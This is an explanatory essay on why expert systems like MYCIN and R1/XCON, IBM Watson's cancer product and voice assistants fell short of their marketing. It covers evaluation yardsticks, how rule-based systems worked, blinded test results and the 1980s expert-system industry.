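# Why expert systems, IBM Watson and voice assistants fell short of their marketing

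## What was promised, and how to judge whether a product delivered

Since about 1980, companies have repeatedly sold artificial intelligence (AI) products that they said could do a whole job but that did only part of it. The best-known case is IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer that beat the two strongest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM went on to sell a version of it to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. Three years after sales began, only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health-news outlet STAT published in Scientific American. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it was buying data and software from IBM's health business.

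AI is a loose label for programs that do things people normally need intelligence to do, such as diagnosing a fault or following a spoken request, and for the research field that builds them.

### The products, their makers and their buyers

In the 1980s, expert systems became the first AI products to reach a large market. An expert system is a program that gives advice in one narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". A system for repairing machines might include the rule "if the motor hums but does not turn, and the fuse is intact, then suspect a seized bearing". A working system could hold hundreds or thousands of rules.

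Expert-system vendors were specialised software firms and computer makers, and most of their customers were large organisations. A trade newsletter, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), estimated that manufacturers accounted for 34% of use, defence and other government agencies for 24% and financial firms for 18%. These figures are rough, and the newsletter's editors described their own method as less than scientific. Customers usually bought a tool for building expert systems and wrote the rules themselves. When a system disappointed, the fault could therefore lie in the vendor's tool or the customer's rules, and it is often hard to tell which from outside.

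Software companies followed with assistants for home and office computers. Most people remember the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office best. IBM sold Watson's cancer product to hospitals for $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products the hospital bought. Voice assistants, mainly Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, came with the phones and speakers that the general public bought.

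Both companies have since rebuilt their assistants around language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Amazon presented its new Alexa in February 2025, and Day and Gurman (2025) described it as the assistant's biggest overhaul yet in *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*. In June 2026, Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) introduced "an entirely new version of Siri" called Siri AI. The public got it on 14 September, the date given in Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

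### Demonstrations, hype and the whole job

The product a customer receives can differ a great deal from the research system that made its name. IBM, for example, used the name "Watson" for both its quiz machine and its cancer adviser, which worked differently.

Buyers often first see a product in a demonstration, where the vendor picks the cases and the setting. A magazine article quoted in *Ouch*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes an "immersion room" at IBM's Watson headquarters in Manhattan, which opened in 2014. Prospective clients and journalists sat there on swivelling stools while graphics moved across curved screens. Visitors could not learn there whether the product gave good advice. The quiz match was a much fairer test, because Watson faced strong opponents and questions that were new to it, but it tested only quiz-playing. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson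 Will See You...Someday* puts the match's audience at 15 million people.

Many viewers of such a performance see a machine do one narrow thing astonishingly well and assume that it has made some progress towards general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) calls this the "first-step fallacy", a term she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. IBM encouraged the inference by describing Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems".

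Hype is a claim about what a product can do that goes beyond the evidence. The person making the claim may believe it, and it may come true later.

The most important claims here are those that state or imply that a product works end-to-end, meaning that it does the whole job, from the raw material as it arrives to a result that someone can act on. Advising on a cancer patient, for instance, involves reading the medical record, picking out the relevant facts, choosing among treatments, and fitting the choice to what the patient wants and what the hospital can provide. Watson's cancer product recommended treatments, but staff typed in the patient's details where the hospital had not linked it to the medical records. When the program extracted details from a record itself, IBM said that a clinician had to verify them.

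Doing one step of a job well is much easier than doing every step well. Suppose a job has five steps and a program gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and nobody catches them, the program completes the whole job correctly about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get the whole job right 95% of the time, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on every step. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise 95% accuracy per step to customers who will get a correct final result only about 77% of the time.

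### Four yardsticks

It is hard to define what it means for a product to "work". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and finds a problem with each. A product might work if it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It might work if it lives up to the vendor's claims, but the vendor may have chosen a specification too weak to solve the customer's problem. Or it might work if it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but that definition is broad enough to include ethical complaints that have little to do with performance. It is safer to use several measurements and see where they disagree. Four are available, at least in part, for most of these products: accuracy on test cases, continued use by customers, sales against forecast, and performance against the maker's own claims.

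Accuracy on test cases is the easiest of these criteria to measure, by counting how many cases with known answers the program gets right. The result depends heavily on who picked the cases, and some fields have no agreed right answers. Studies of Watson's cancer product therefore reported concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched what a group of doctors chose. Concordance ranged from about 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Even 96% is weak evidence of value, because a program can match doctors' existing practice without improving on it.

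Continued use is a harder test than a demonstration, because customers must keep spending staff time on the product. The best early evidence comes from Gill (1995), *Early Expert-Systems*, a telephone survey of commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, owners had stopped using most of the systems it traced, while about a third still thrived. Use is an imperfect measure, though, because a firm may drop a good program when it closes the department that ran it, or keep a poor one because nobody wants to admit that buying it was a mistake.

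When sales fall short of a forecast, the fault may lie with the product or with the forecast. Cutter Information Corp. projected that vendors would sell 7,000 mid-priced expert-system tools in the United States in 1989. They sold about 4,500, more than a third below the forecast but over a quarter more than the roughly 3,500 sold the year before. Income from tools for mainframes, the big central computers of large companies, doubled from $11 million to about $22 million but still missed the $25 million forecast. This growth would have been little comfort to a vendor that had hired staff based on the forecast. Longer-range predictions were further off. Gill mentions a predicted $4 billion market that turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

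A product can be judged against its maker's own claims, but some are much easier to check than others. A day or so after the quiz broadcasts, IBM and Nuance's *IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology* (2011) gave a timeline of 18 to 24 months for the first commercial health products from a joint project with Nuance, a speech-recognition company. That timeline is easy to check. It is much harder to say what would count against the statement on IBM's website, which Mitchell quotes, that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages".

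People at the same company also describe its products differently. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* reports that David Ferrucci, who led the research behind the quiz machine, said the aim was not to model the human brain. Years later, an IBM sales representative talked of the cancer product finding "even new approaches" to care, while IBM executives told STAT the product was in its infancy. The fair standard is what the company told customers before they paid, so in practice the sales representative's claims matter more than the researcher's.

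An invented example shows how a product can do well on some of the four criteria and badly on others. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, and advertises it as a replacement for the pharmacist's check. Of 1,000 old prescriptions, the program judges 970 correctly and a typical pharmacist 940. The company expected to sell it to 200 hospitals and sells it to 240. But someone has to type in each prescription, which takes four minutes, while a pharmacist can check one by eye in a minute. A hospital that handles 300 prescriptions a day therefore replaces five hours of checking with twenty hours of typing. A year later, 30 hospitals still use the program.

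| Yardstick | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on test cases | 970 of 1,000 right, against 940 for a pharmacist | Pass |
| Continued use | 30 of 240 hospitals after a year | Fail |
| Sales against forecast | 240 sold, 200 expected | Pass |
| The maker's claim | Staff still type in the prescription, ring the doctor and sign | Fail |

A journalist could write a triumphant article or a scathing one about this program without getting a single number wrong.

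Alexa is a real product with a similarly split record. Amazon says it has sold more than 600 million devices that carry it, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption*, though that figure doesn't show how many are in use. *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant* recounts that people relied on Alexa more for timers, sports scores and music than for buying things, and that its revenue lagged. It did well as a kitchen timer but badly as the shopping tool Amazon had wanted.

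### Three explanations for the gap

A product can fall short of its marketing for three main reasons: the technology cannot do the job, the organisations that buy it cannot fit it into their work, or the claims raise expectations that no product could meet. More than one reason can apply to the same product, but each should produce a different pattern of results on the yardsticks.

If the technology was at fault, the program should do badly on new cases even when the customer is willing, well funded and patient. Mitchell blames the technology for the failure of expert systems. They were brittle, meaning they failed abruptly on cases slightly outside what their builders had planned for. This happened because specialists rely on a great deal of common sense that they never think to put into a rule, and adding more rules would not have fixed the problem.

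If the organisations were at fault, a program should pass its tests and justify its cost but still fall out of use. Gill found roughly this. Many expert systems were short-lived because users would not accept them, developers left, organisations had trouble moving from building a system to maintaining it, and managers' priorities shifted, not because the systems missed their technical or economic targets. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, likewise stressed the effect on users' jobs and the match between the tool and the business problem. They also listed users' expectations, which marketing can influence.

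If a product's claims were at fault, we would expect it to do something useful, keep the customers who wanted only that, and disappoint everybody else. Raji and colleagues attribute part of Watson's trouble in health care to this kind of overselling. The product may have been quite capable of specific tasks, but it was sold as a cure for everything wrong with medicine. The expert-system market of 1989 looks somewhat similar. Cutter Information Corp. reported that companies using the technology were growing steadily more confident in it, after two years in which several vendors had gone out of business. Its newsletter served managers and developers of expert systems, so it probably leaned towards good news, but it also reported the vendors' losses openly.

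The explanation that blames marketing claims also applies to the field as a whole. Mitchell describes a cycle in which confident predictions attract money, progress stalls, and funding and commercial interest then fall across the field. This decline is known as an AI winter. Experiments can partly show whether advertising and press coverage cause the distrust or whether people would have lost faith anyway after using the products, and researchers have run some of these experiments.

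The causes of failure that researchers find depend a good deal on which cases they study. Raji and colleagues began with a database of more than 800 incidents, compiled by journalism professionals, and kept the 283 in which the technology itself was connected to the failure, deliberately excluding failures in its surroundings. Unsurprisingly, their categories mostly cover impossible tasks, bad engineering, systems that failed after deployment, and false claims, with little about staff who ignored a working tool. Gill started from a catalogue of systems that companies had built, many of which were abandoned too quietly to interest journalists, and found mostly management problems.

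Some failures are also hard to classify as the product's fault or the customer's. In the prescription example, the vendor can blame hospitals for not linking the program to their records, and the hospitals can blame the program for being unable to read a prescription. The same is true of the systems in Gill's survey whose developers left. If an expert system stops being useful once the two people who built it take other jobs, its owner has a staffing problem, but also a technology that depends too heavily on its builders.

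## How expert systems worked and what the first ones achieved, 1972–1982

The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s followed a design that university researchers had developed during the 1970s. Two programs did the most to make it famous. MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers began in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. R1, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out how to assemble the company's VAX computers. Digital called it XCON. Both did well when specialists judged their output, but only R1 went into daily use.

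### The parts of an expert system

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the Stanford project, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base contains the system's rules and facts, and the inference engine chooses rules and applies them to the case at hand. Most systems also have a user interface, and MYCIN had a program that explained its advice by showing the rules behind it.

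Ordinary programs of the time mixed knowledge of a subject with the instructions for using it. Expert systems kept the knowledge, written as rules, separate from the engine that applied it, so a specialist who learned of a new drug could add a rule without changing the engine. This separation later allowed vendors to sell the engine alone, as a "shell".

An inference engine can run through its rules in either direction. A program about cars might contain the rules "if the battery is flat, then the starter has no power" and "if the starter has no power, then the engine will not turn". Forward chaining starts from the data. Given a flat battery, the program applies the first rule, then the second, and concludes that the engine will not turn. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether the engine will turn. The program finds the rule that could settle it, which depends on the starter,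 then the rule about the starter, which depends on the battery, and then prompts the user to enter whether the battery is flat.

Both directions reach the same conclusion, but they suit different jobs. Working backward helps when data are expensive to collect, because the user supplies only what is relevant to the question. Working forward makes sense when all the data arrive at the start, as with a purchase order.

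### MYCIN: from a possible infection back to the evidence

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. The Stanford group first planned a program that would check doctors' prescriptions automatically, but it would have needed data from three separate hospital computers. They instead built a consultation program that asked the doctor questions and took typed answers. One attraction of this design was that it did not require linking the three computers.

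MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives one that runs, in slightly plainer words:

> If the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped, and grows in air, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true) that gives the strength of a conclusion. A value of 0 means there is either no evidence or equal evidence for and against. The specialists who supplied the rules also chose these numbers.

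Suppose MYCIN is trying to establish the organism's class. The engine looks up the rules about class, finds this one, and checks each of its three conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the engine treats it as false and drops the rule. Suppose it finds that the organism is Gram-negative with certainty 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and growing in air with 0.6. It takes the lowest figure, 0.6, as its confidence in the three conditions together. It then multiplies this by the rule's own certainty factor, a step Lacher describes in *Stanford Certainty Factor Algebra*. Here that factor is 0.8, so the result is 0.48.

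Often several rules support the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive factors, *a* and *b*, with the formula

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

If one rule supports a conclusion with a certainty of 0.4 and another with 0.6, the combined certainty is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.6 short of certainty, and the second closes 60% of that gap. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives the same answer, 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. A third rule worth 0.5 would raise the total to 0.88. Each additional supporting rule raises the total, but it never reaches 1 unless one of the rules is itself certain.

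The formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so if both rules depend on the same smear under the same microscope, 0.76 is too high. It is identical to the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, although the Stanford group did not intend certainty factors as probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter on the project, recounts that the group began with probability theory and gradually moved away from it. The computer scientist David Heckerman later showed, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's own designers, recommended a replacement grounded in probability theory.

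Rough arithmetic can still produce good prescriptions, particularly if the right drug usually ranks well ahead of the others. Finding out whether MYCIN's prescriptions were good required a test.

### The blinded test

The Stanford group had already tested MYCIN on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with one another about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a later test on meningitis, in which the judges were not told where each piece of advice came from.

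A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten patients from the records of a county hospital. The cases were deliberately hard and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the point of treatment and gave the same summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a hospital resident and a medical student. The doctors and the student could consult any book and take as long as they liked. With the treatment each patient had received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

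Eight specialists from outside Stanford, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that a computer had written any of them. Each specialist counted a prescription as acceptable if they thought it was equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber therefore received 80 ratings.

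| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases most judges accepted (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
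| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings, far too few to show that it was better. A statistical test found significant differences among the ten prescribers, but the student's 30% must account for much of that. The result supports the conclusion that MYCIN chose drugs for these patients about as well as Stanford's specialists did, which was remarkable in 1979.

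MYCIN's score of 65% is less poor than it looks because the judges disagreed so much with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN selected penicillin, as four of the eight judges had. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable. The county hospital's doctors matched MYCIN on two of the three measures partly by using more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

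Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. The test began after someone had already examined the patient, read the chart and summarized the relevant facts. MYCIN prescribed treatment from that summary, so the study could not show how it would do with a busy doctor at the keyboard. Nobody measured whether patients would have recovered more often.

### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

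Stanford never put MYCIN into routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing further evaluation before clinical use. Three years later, Yu and colleagues had blinded results but still listed MYCIN's acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications as open questions.

It is hard to know how much each of these mattered, but MYCIN's design suggests one serious obstacle. Because the group had avoided linking the hospital's computers, a doctor who wanted advice had to sit at a terminal and type answers one at a time, including some that those computers already held. The program also covered only a few kinds of infection, so doctors could not rely on it as a general adviser. Its advice was current because people kept adding material from recent journals. A hospital that adopted it would have needed somebody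 to continue that work and somebody to answer for the advice when it was wrong.

MYCIN passed its test but then went unused, partly because of a failure of organisation and partly because of a limit of the technology. It could not read a patient's chart, so doctors had the burden of typing in the information. Overselling was not the cause, as its makers suggested that it could help doctors with little experience of particular infections and asked for trials in a clinical environment.

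### R1: from the order forward to the finished computer

Digital let customers choose from so many options that most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Before the factory could build one, employees called technical editors had to check that the order was complete and draw diagrams of where everything went. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a Digital employee, calls this work a bottleneck that many attempts at automation had failed to remove. In *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik count three earlier attempts and blame at least part of the failure on conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of the program interacted or to add new knowledge.

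R1 took an order for a VAX-11/780, added any missing parts, and produced the diagrams. A typical order had about 90 components. According to *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report by the program's main author, the catalogue then held about 420, and a person configuring a machine needed to know around eight properties of each, such as its voltage or how many devices it could control. That is over 3,300 facts, not counting the rules for fitting parts together.

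The program split the job into six stages, in the order that Digital's specialists used:

1. Check the order for mismatched or missing parts.
2. Fill the main processor cabinets.
3. Fill the expansion cabinets with boxes and circuit boards.
4. Assign connection panels.
5. Lay the machine out on the floor.
6. Choose the cables.

Within each stage, the engine compared every rule with a working memory that initially held the contents of the order. It picked one rule whose conditions matched, applied it, updated the memory and started again.

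Four rules about power supplies show how this worked. The ordinary rule installed a module's power supply if the module was in a cabinet, there was room for the supply, and one was available. If the order had no supply left, a second rule added one of the right voltage and frequency. Unibus adaptors, a type of module, also needed a particular regulator, so a special rule installed the supply and the regulator together. An adaptor matched both the ordinary and the special rule, but the engine applied whichever rule matched more of the data, so it used the special one. If the order lacked the regulator, a fourth rule added it first. Programmers could deal with most exceptions by adding a rule without changing the old one.

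R1 hardly ever had to undo a decision, because it worked through its stages in a sequence that settled each question before anything depended on the answer. The exception was packing circuit boards into boxes, where the program sometimes tried several arrangements. On 20 sample orders, it applied an average of 1,056 rules and used about two and a half minutes of computer time per order. One order included ten disk drives of the same model but only one controller for them, which could handle eight. R1 configured eight drives, left two out, and noted that the customer might have forgotten a controller.

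### How R1 grew, and how often it was wrong

Knowledge engineering is the technique of interviewing specialists and turning what they know into rules. R1 is an unusually well-documented example, and its author, McDermott, gives its history in the 1981 article *The Formative Years*.

| Period | What happened | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1978 – April 1979 | A prototype handles simple orders; about 60 Digital staff see a demonstration | 250 |
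| May – September 1979 | Specialists criticise its output and the gaps get filled | 750 |
| October – November 1979 | Six specialists check 50 recent orders | about 750 |
| January – May 1980 | Regular use begins; Carnegie Mellon rewrites the program more compactly | about 500 |
| June – December 1980 | All of Digital's US assembly plants start using it; it gains new abilities | 850 |
| From January 1981 | Digital's own staff take over development | growing |

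The rule count fell in 1980 because the rewrite removed duplication and a newer programming language needed fewer housekeeping rules. Before the rewrite, only 480 of the 772 rules concerned configuration itself.

McDermott guessed that his prototype had half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have only a third. The specialists had sincerely assured him that they had told him everything relevant. When they saw a wrong diagram, however, they would mention a condition that seemed obvious in hindsight. Handling the exceptions took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

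McDermott had committed to a program that would get at least 75% of orders right by the end of September 1979, and he delivered it with a day and a half to spare. In the test that followed, R1 made 12 mistakes on 50 orders. All were easy to fix, and ten concerned details finer than the technical editors normally worked out. The specialists checked the orders in groups of ten and sent back the errors for correction after each group, so the program improved during the test. McDermott reported that by April 1980 R1 had processed more than 300 further orders with only nine unacceptable results, or about 3%.

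Then more of the company started using R1. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among five kinds: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. If each report had one cause, errors or gaps in R1's data and rules affected roughly a quarter of all orders. Digital had expected at least 90% of orders to be correct, and many people there were upset.

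The nine failures in 300 and the 40% of orders with complaints can both be accurate. Orders became more complicated over that period, new plants joined, and far more people were looking for faults. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. That seems right, and it is a reason to be careful with any success rate from a program's first few hundred cases.

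Some complaints had nothing to do with configuring computers. In July 1980 a plant manager objected to R1 adding missing parts to orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. When a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. R1's diagrams included parts that nobody had ordered yet, so the technicians could not use the diagrams. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and the fix was to run those orders through R1 twice, once with the added parts and once without.

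Digital persisted. It hired a group of twelve, and by Polit's account most of its members were not AI specialists and needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take the program over. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital nearly cancelled R1 three times, because the words "expert system" had raised very high expectations while the prototype went on making mistakes. McDermott gives part of the credit for its survival to the project's managers, who worked to make sure that nobody counted on more than it could deliver. (Upkeep remained expensive as the rules multiplied.)

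### The 25 million dollars

Accounts of R1 often repeat that it saved Digital $25 million a year, but the origin of the figure is unclear. McDermott put no dollar value on the program in his history of it, and neither did Polit, who wrote from inside Digital a few years later. Bobrow and colleagues describe a "significant monetary advantage" in their case study of R1 but give no amount.

The financial gains would have come partly from orders taking less time to configure and containing fewer errors. Customers did not pay until their machines were running, so a missing cable could delay payment for an entire computer. The diagrams were also more consistent than the technical editors' had been, which let the factory organise its work better. Each editor also got through more orders.

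Without the original calculation, nobody can tell which of these the $25 million includes, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a missing part delays a payment of $100,000 by a month. At 12% annual interest, avoiding the delay is worth about $1,000, so counting the whole payment as savings would overstate the benefit a hundredfold. It also matters whether the $25 million is net of costs, which by 1986 included more than 50 person-years of development.

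The $25 million figure certainly does not describe R1's first year. McDermott (1980), in a second paper titled *R1*, says that the program configured a little over 500 orders between January and June 1980. At about 1,000 orders a year, a $25 million annual saving would average $25,000 per order. Savings on that scale are easier to believe for the mid-1980s, when Digital was using the program far more widely and it could configure over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Even then, the figure is best read as an estimate whose method is unknown. Digital kept paying for R1 and using it, which is the evidence that it was worth having.

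### What there was reason to believe in 1982

By 1982 it was reasonable to believe that a few hundred rules could match specialists at a narrow task if someone supplied the case in a tidy form. MYCIN showed this by choosing drugs from a written summary, and R1 did so by turning an order into diagrams. R1 also showed that a company without a staff of AI researchers could learn to run such a program in a couple of years with outside help.

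The choice of task had a lot to do with R1's success. The Carnegie Mellon group almost began with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and looser rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. The VAX had a finite parts list, stored in a database. Technicians found out whether a diagram was right by building the machine, and they reported errors to the programmers on a form. A doctor using MYCIN would have had little of this. There was no complete parts list for a patient, and even the specialists could not agree on whether penicillin alone was a mistake.

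Success at one task did not carry over to the next. Bobrow and colleagues call MYCIN a "shallow" system because its rules linked symptoms to diseases and treatments without any model of how a disease causes its symptoms. It had no other way to reason about cases its rules did not cover. A program for another subject would need new interviews with specialists in that subject, and new rules for its many rare exceptions.

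McDermott also worried that his supporters at Digital thought R1 would eventually be finished. He expected that, like a human expert, it would never be finished and would keep making occasional mistakes for as long as anyone used it. He wondered whether a large corporation would be emotionally prepared to give real responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

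## How expert systems were sold, 1980–1986

While Digital was learning how much work R1 needed, university researchers were founding companies to sell the same technology to other businesses. The press called four of the software firms the "Gang of Four": Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which came out of Stanford; Carnegie Group, started by four Carnegie Mellon scientists; and Inference, based near Los Angeles. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), both offshoots of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research.

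### What the companies sold, and for how much

All four software firms sold shells, which customers had to fill with their own rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a report by the market-research firm INPUT for corporate computer managers, lists prices for most of the products. Phillips's MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), traces the companies' origins and investors through press archives and more than twenty interviews.

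| Company | Founded | Main product | List price, 1985 | Investors by 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 1979 | ART, a shell mainly for Lisp machines | $48,000–60,000 | Lockheed, Ford, venture capital |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | KEE, a shell for Lisp machines | $60,000 | Public shareholders, CSK of Japan |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | M.1, a shell for the IBM PC | $12,500 | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, NYNEX, FMC |
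| | | S.1, a larger shell | $50,000–80,000 | |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Knowledge Craft, a shell, and custom systems | Not listed | Digital, Boeing, Ford, Texas Instruments |
| Symbolics | 1980 | The 3600 Lisp machine | $59,000–84,000 | Venture capital, then public shareholders |
| LMI | 1980 | The Lambda Lisp machine | $66,500 | Texas Instruments, venture capital |

KEE and a Symbolics 3600 to run it on together cost between $119,000 and $144,000, not including the work of writing rules. M.1 ran on an ordinary PC and cost about a fifth as much as KEE, but INPUT thought that on larger problems such small tools were good only for prototypes and training staff.

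Customers also paid for a lot of training and consultancy. Teknowledge began by selling courses, from a one-day executive briefing to a six-month programme. In the second half of 1985, services brought in half its sales and software only a quarter. IntelliCorp charged three times the industry average for training, but according to Phillips, IntelliCorp's own engineers still built, or closely helped to build, most of the successful KEE systems. Buyers who wanted a working system were largely paying for consultancy, which wasn't on the price list.

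Carnegie Group had customers before it had anything to sell. Digital offered it contracts, as well as equipment in exchange for shares, and the founders had to "reverse engineer a business plan" so that Digital would sign. Mark Fox, one of the four founders, told this story at a reunion of the industry's pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Fox was giving talks on AI at Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments, and when he mentioned the new company over lunch, his hosts asked whether they could invest. Several did, and also guaranteed millions of dollars of projects. Many of them wanted to explore what AI might do for them and had no particular problem to solve. Part of Carnegie Group's early revenue therefore came from its own shareholders, and that revenue is better evidence of curiosity about expert systems than of satisfaction with them.

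### How a biology company became an AI company

IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, which sold software to biologists. Peter Friedland, one of its founders, described the software's origin in another session of the reunion, also in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). His group at Stanford had been doing AI research on planning experiments. To repay the biologists who gave their time, the group wrote some "fairly simple programs" for analysing DNA sequences, and those were what other laboratories asked for.

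When the company went public in December 1983, a Dow Jones report described its products as "computer programs based on artificial intelligence technology for biotechnology and other applications". Most of its revenue then came from the DNA software, and KEE had only just reached the market. According to Friedland, the prospectus dealt almost entirely with biology. The next share offering, in 1985, raised a little over $22 million, and its prospectus dealt almost exclusively with expert systems.

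IntelliCorp's revenue rose from a little over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985, and expert systems accounted for most of the growth. The *Chicago Sun-Times* picked IntelliCorp as a high-potential stock in November 1985, although the company had reported no earnings since 1980.

### XCON as a sales argument

Sellers of expert systems could point to R1, which Digital called XCON. INPUT called it perhaps the best example of AI moving from a university into industry, but questioned what it proved. IBM checked orders for a more complex product line, in higher volumes, without an expert system. INPUT suspected that nobody had worked out what XCON cost to develop. It found the upkeep "ominous" because the program had grown to 2,500 rules and depended on people with a rare skill. INPUT had no inside knowledge of Digital and relied on Polit's published article, but these were sensible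 questions for a buyer to ask.

A reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blog memoir by someone who dealt with AI vendors in the 1980s, gives a less flattering description. The commenter, who helped move XCON from research into Digital's own use, was first told in the sales pitch that rules were a simple way to express expert knowledge. In practice, adding a few new rules would send the program into an endless loop, and finding the cause took hours. The programmers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order, which gave up much of the advertised benefit of an engine that chose the best rule by itself. They wrote some of the hardest parts in ordinary Lisp. This is one person's memory, decades later, and the same person says XCON "proved quite useful".

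For a customer choosing a shell, the bigger problem was that none of XCON's rules came with it.

### The promise to capture knowledge

Sellers of expert systems generally argued that a company could copy its specialists' knowledge once it had that knowledge in the form of rules. A firm with one outstanding repair engineer and fifty branches could put a copy of the engineer's knowledge in every branch. Copying the finished program was almost free, but turning the engineer's knowledge into rules was expensive, and the seller of a shell left that work to the customer.

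In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) writes that shells were not a viable business because acquiring knowledge was the main cost of an expert system, so customers wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their own line of work. INPUT had noted the same cost in 1985, along with an "extreme shortage" of people who knew how to use the tools.

The people who sold expert systems never agreed on how hard it was to capture experts' knowledge. At the 2018 reunion, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded both IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, still called it a myth that specialists' unspoken knowledge is hard to draw out. He said a good knowledge engineer could do it. Peter Hart, who had founded a rival firm, replied with an example of how an expert's rules can be easy to extract but wrong. He had interviewed a senior vice-president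 in charge of judging risks at one of the country's largest commercial insurers. The man believed that a coin that had come up tails nine times in a row was due for heads.

Doug Lenat, another Teknowledge founder, said that new systems stayed expensive because each one started without the millions of everyday facts that all people share. Friedland disagreed and thought systems became quicker to build as the tools improved.

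Some people outside the field took the promise literally. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-system companies. The developer believed that these programs held everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet. "No, but that's what expert systems are," the developer replied. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the proceedings of the 1984 conference panel where Schank told the story.

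### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's government, companies and universities began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI practical by 1992. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which presented the project as a challenge to the rest of the world. Phillips judges that Feigenbaum set out to scare readers into action and succeeded. The book drew attention and money to AI, though the fear that Japan was about to dominate the field proved unfounded.

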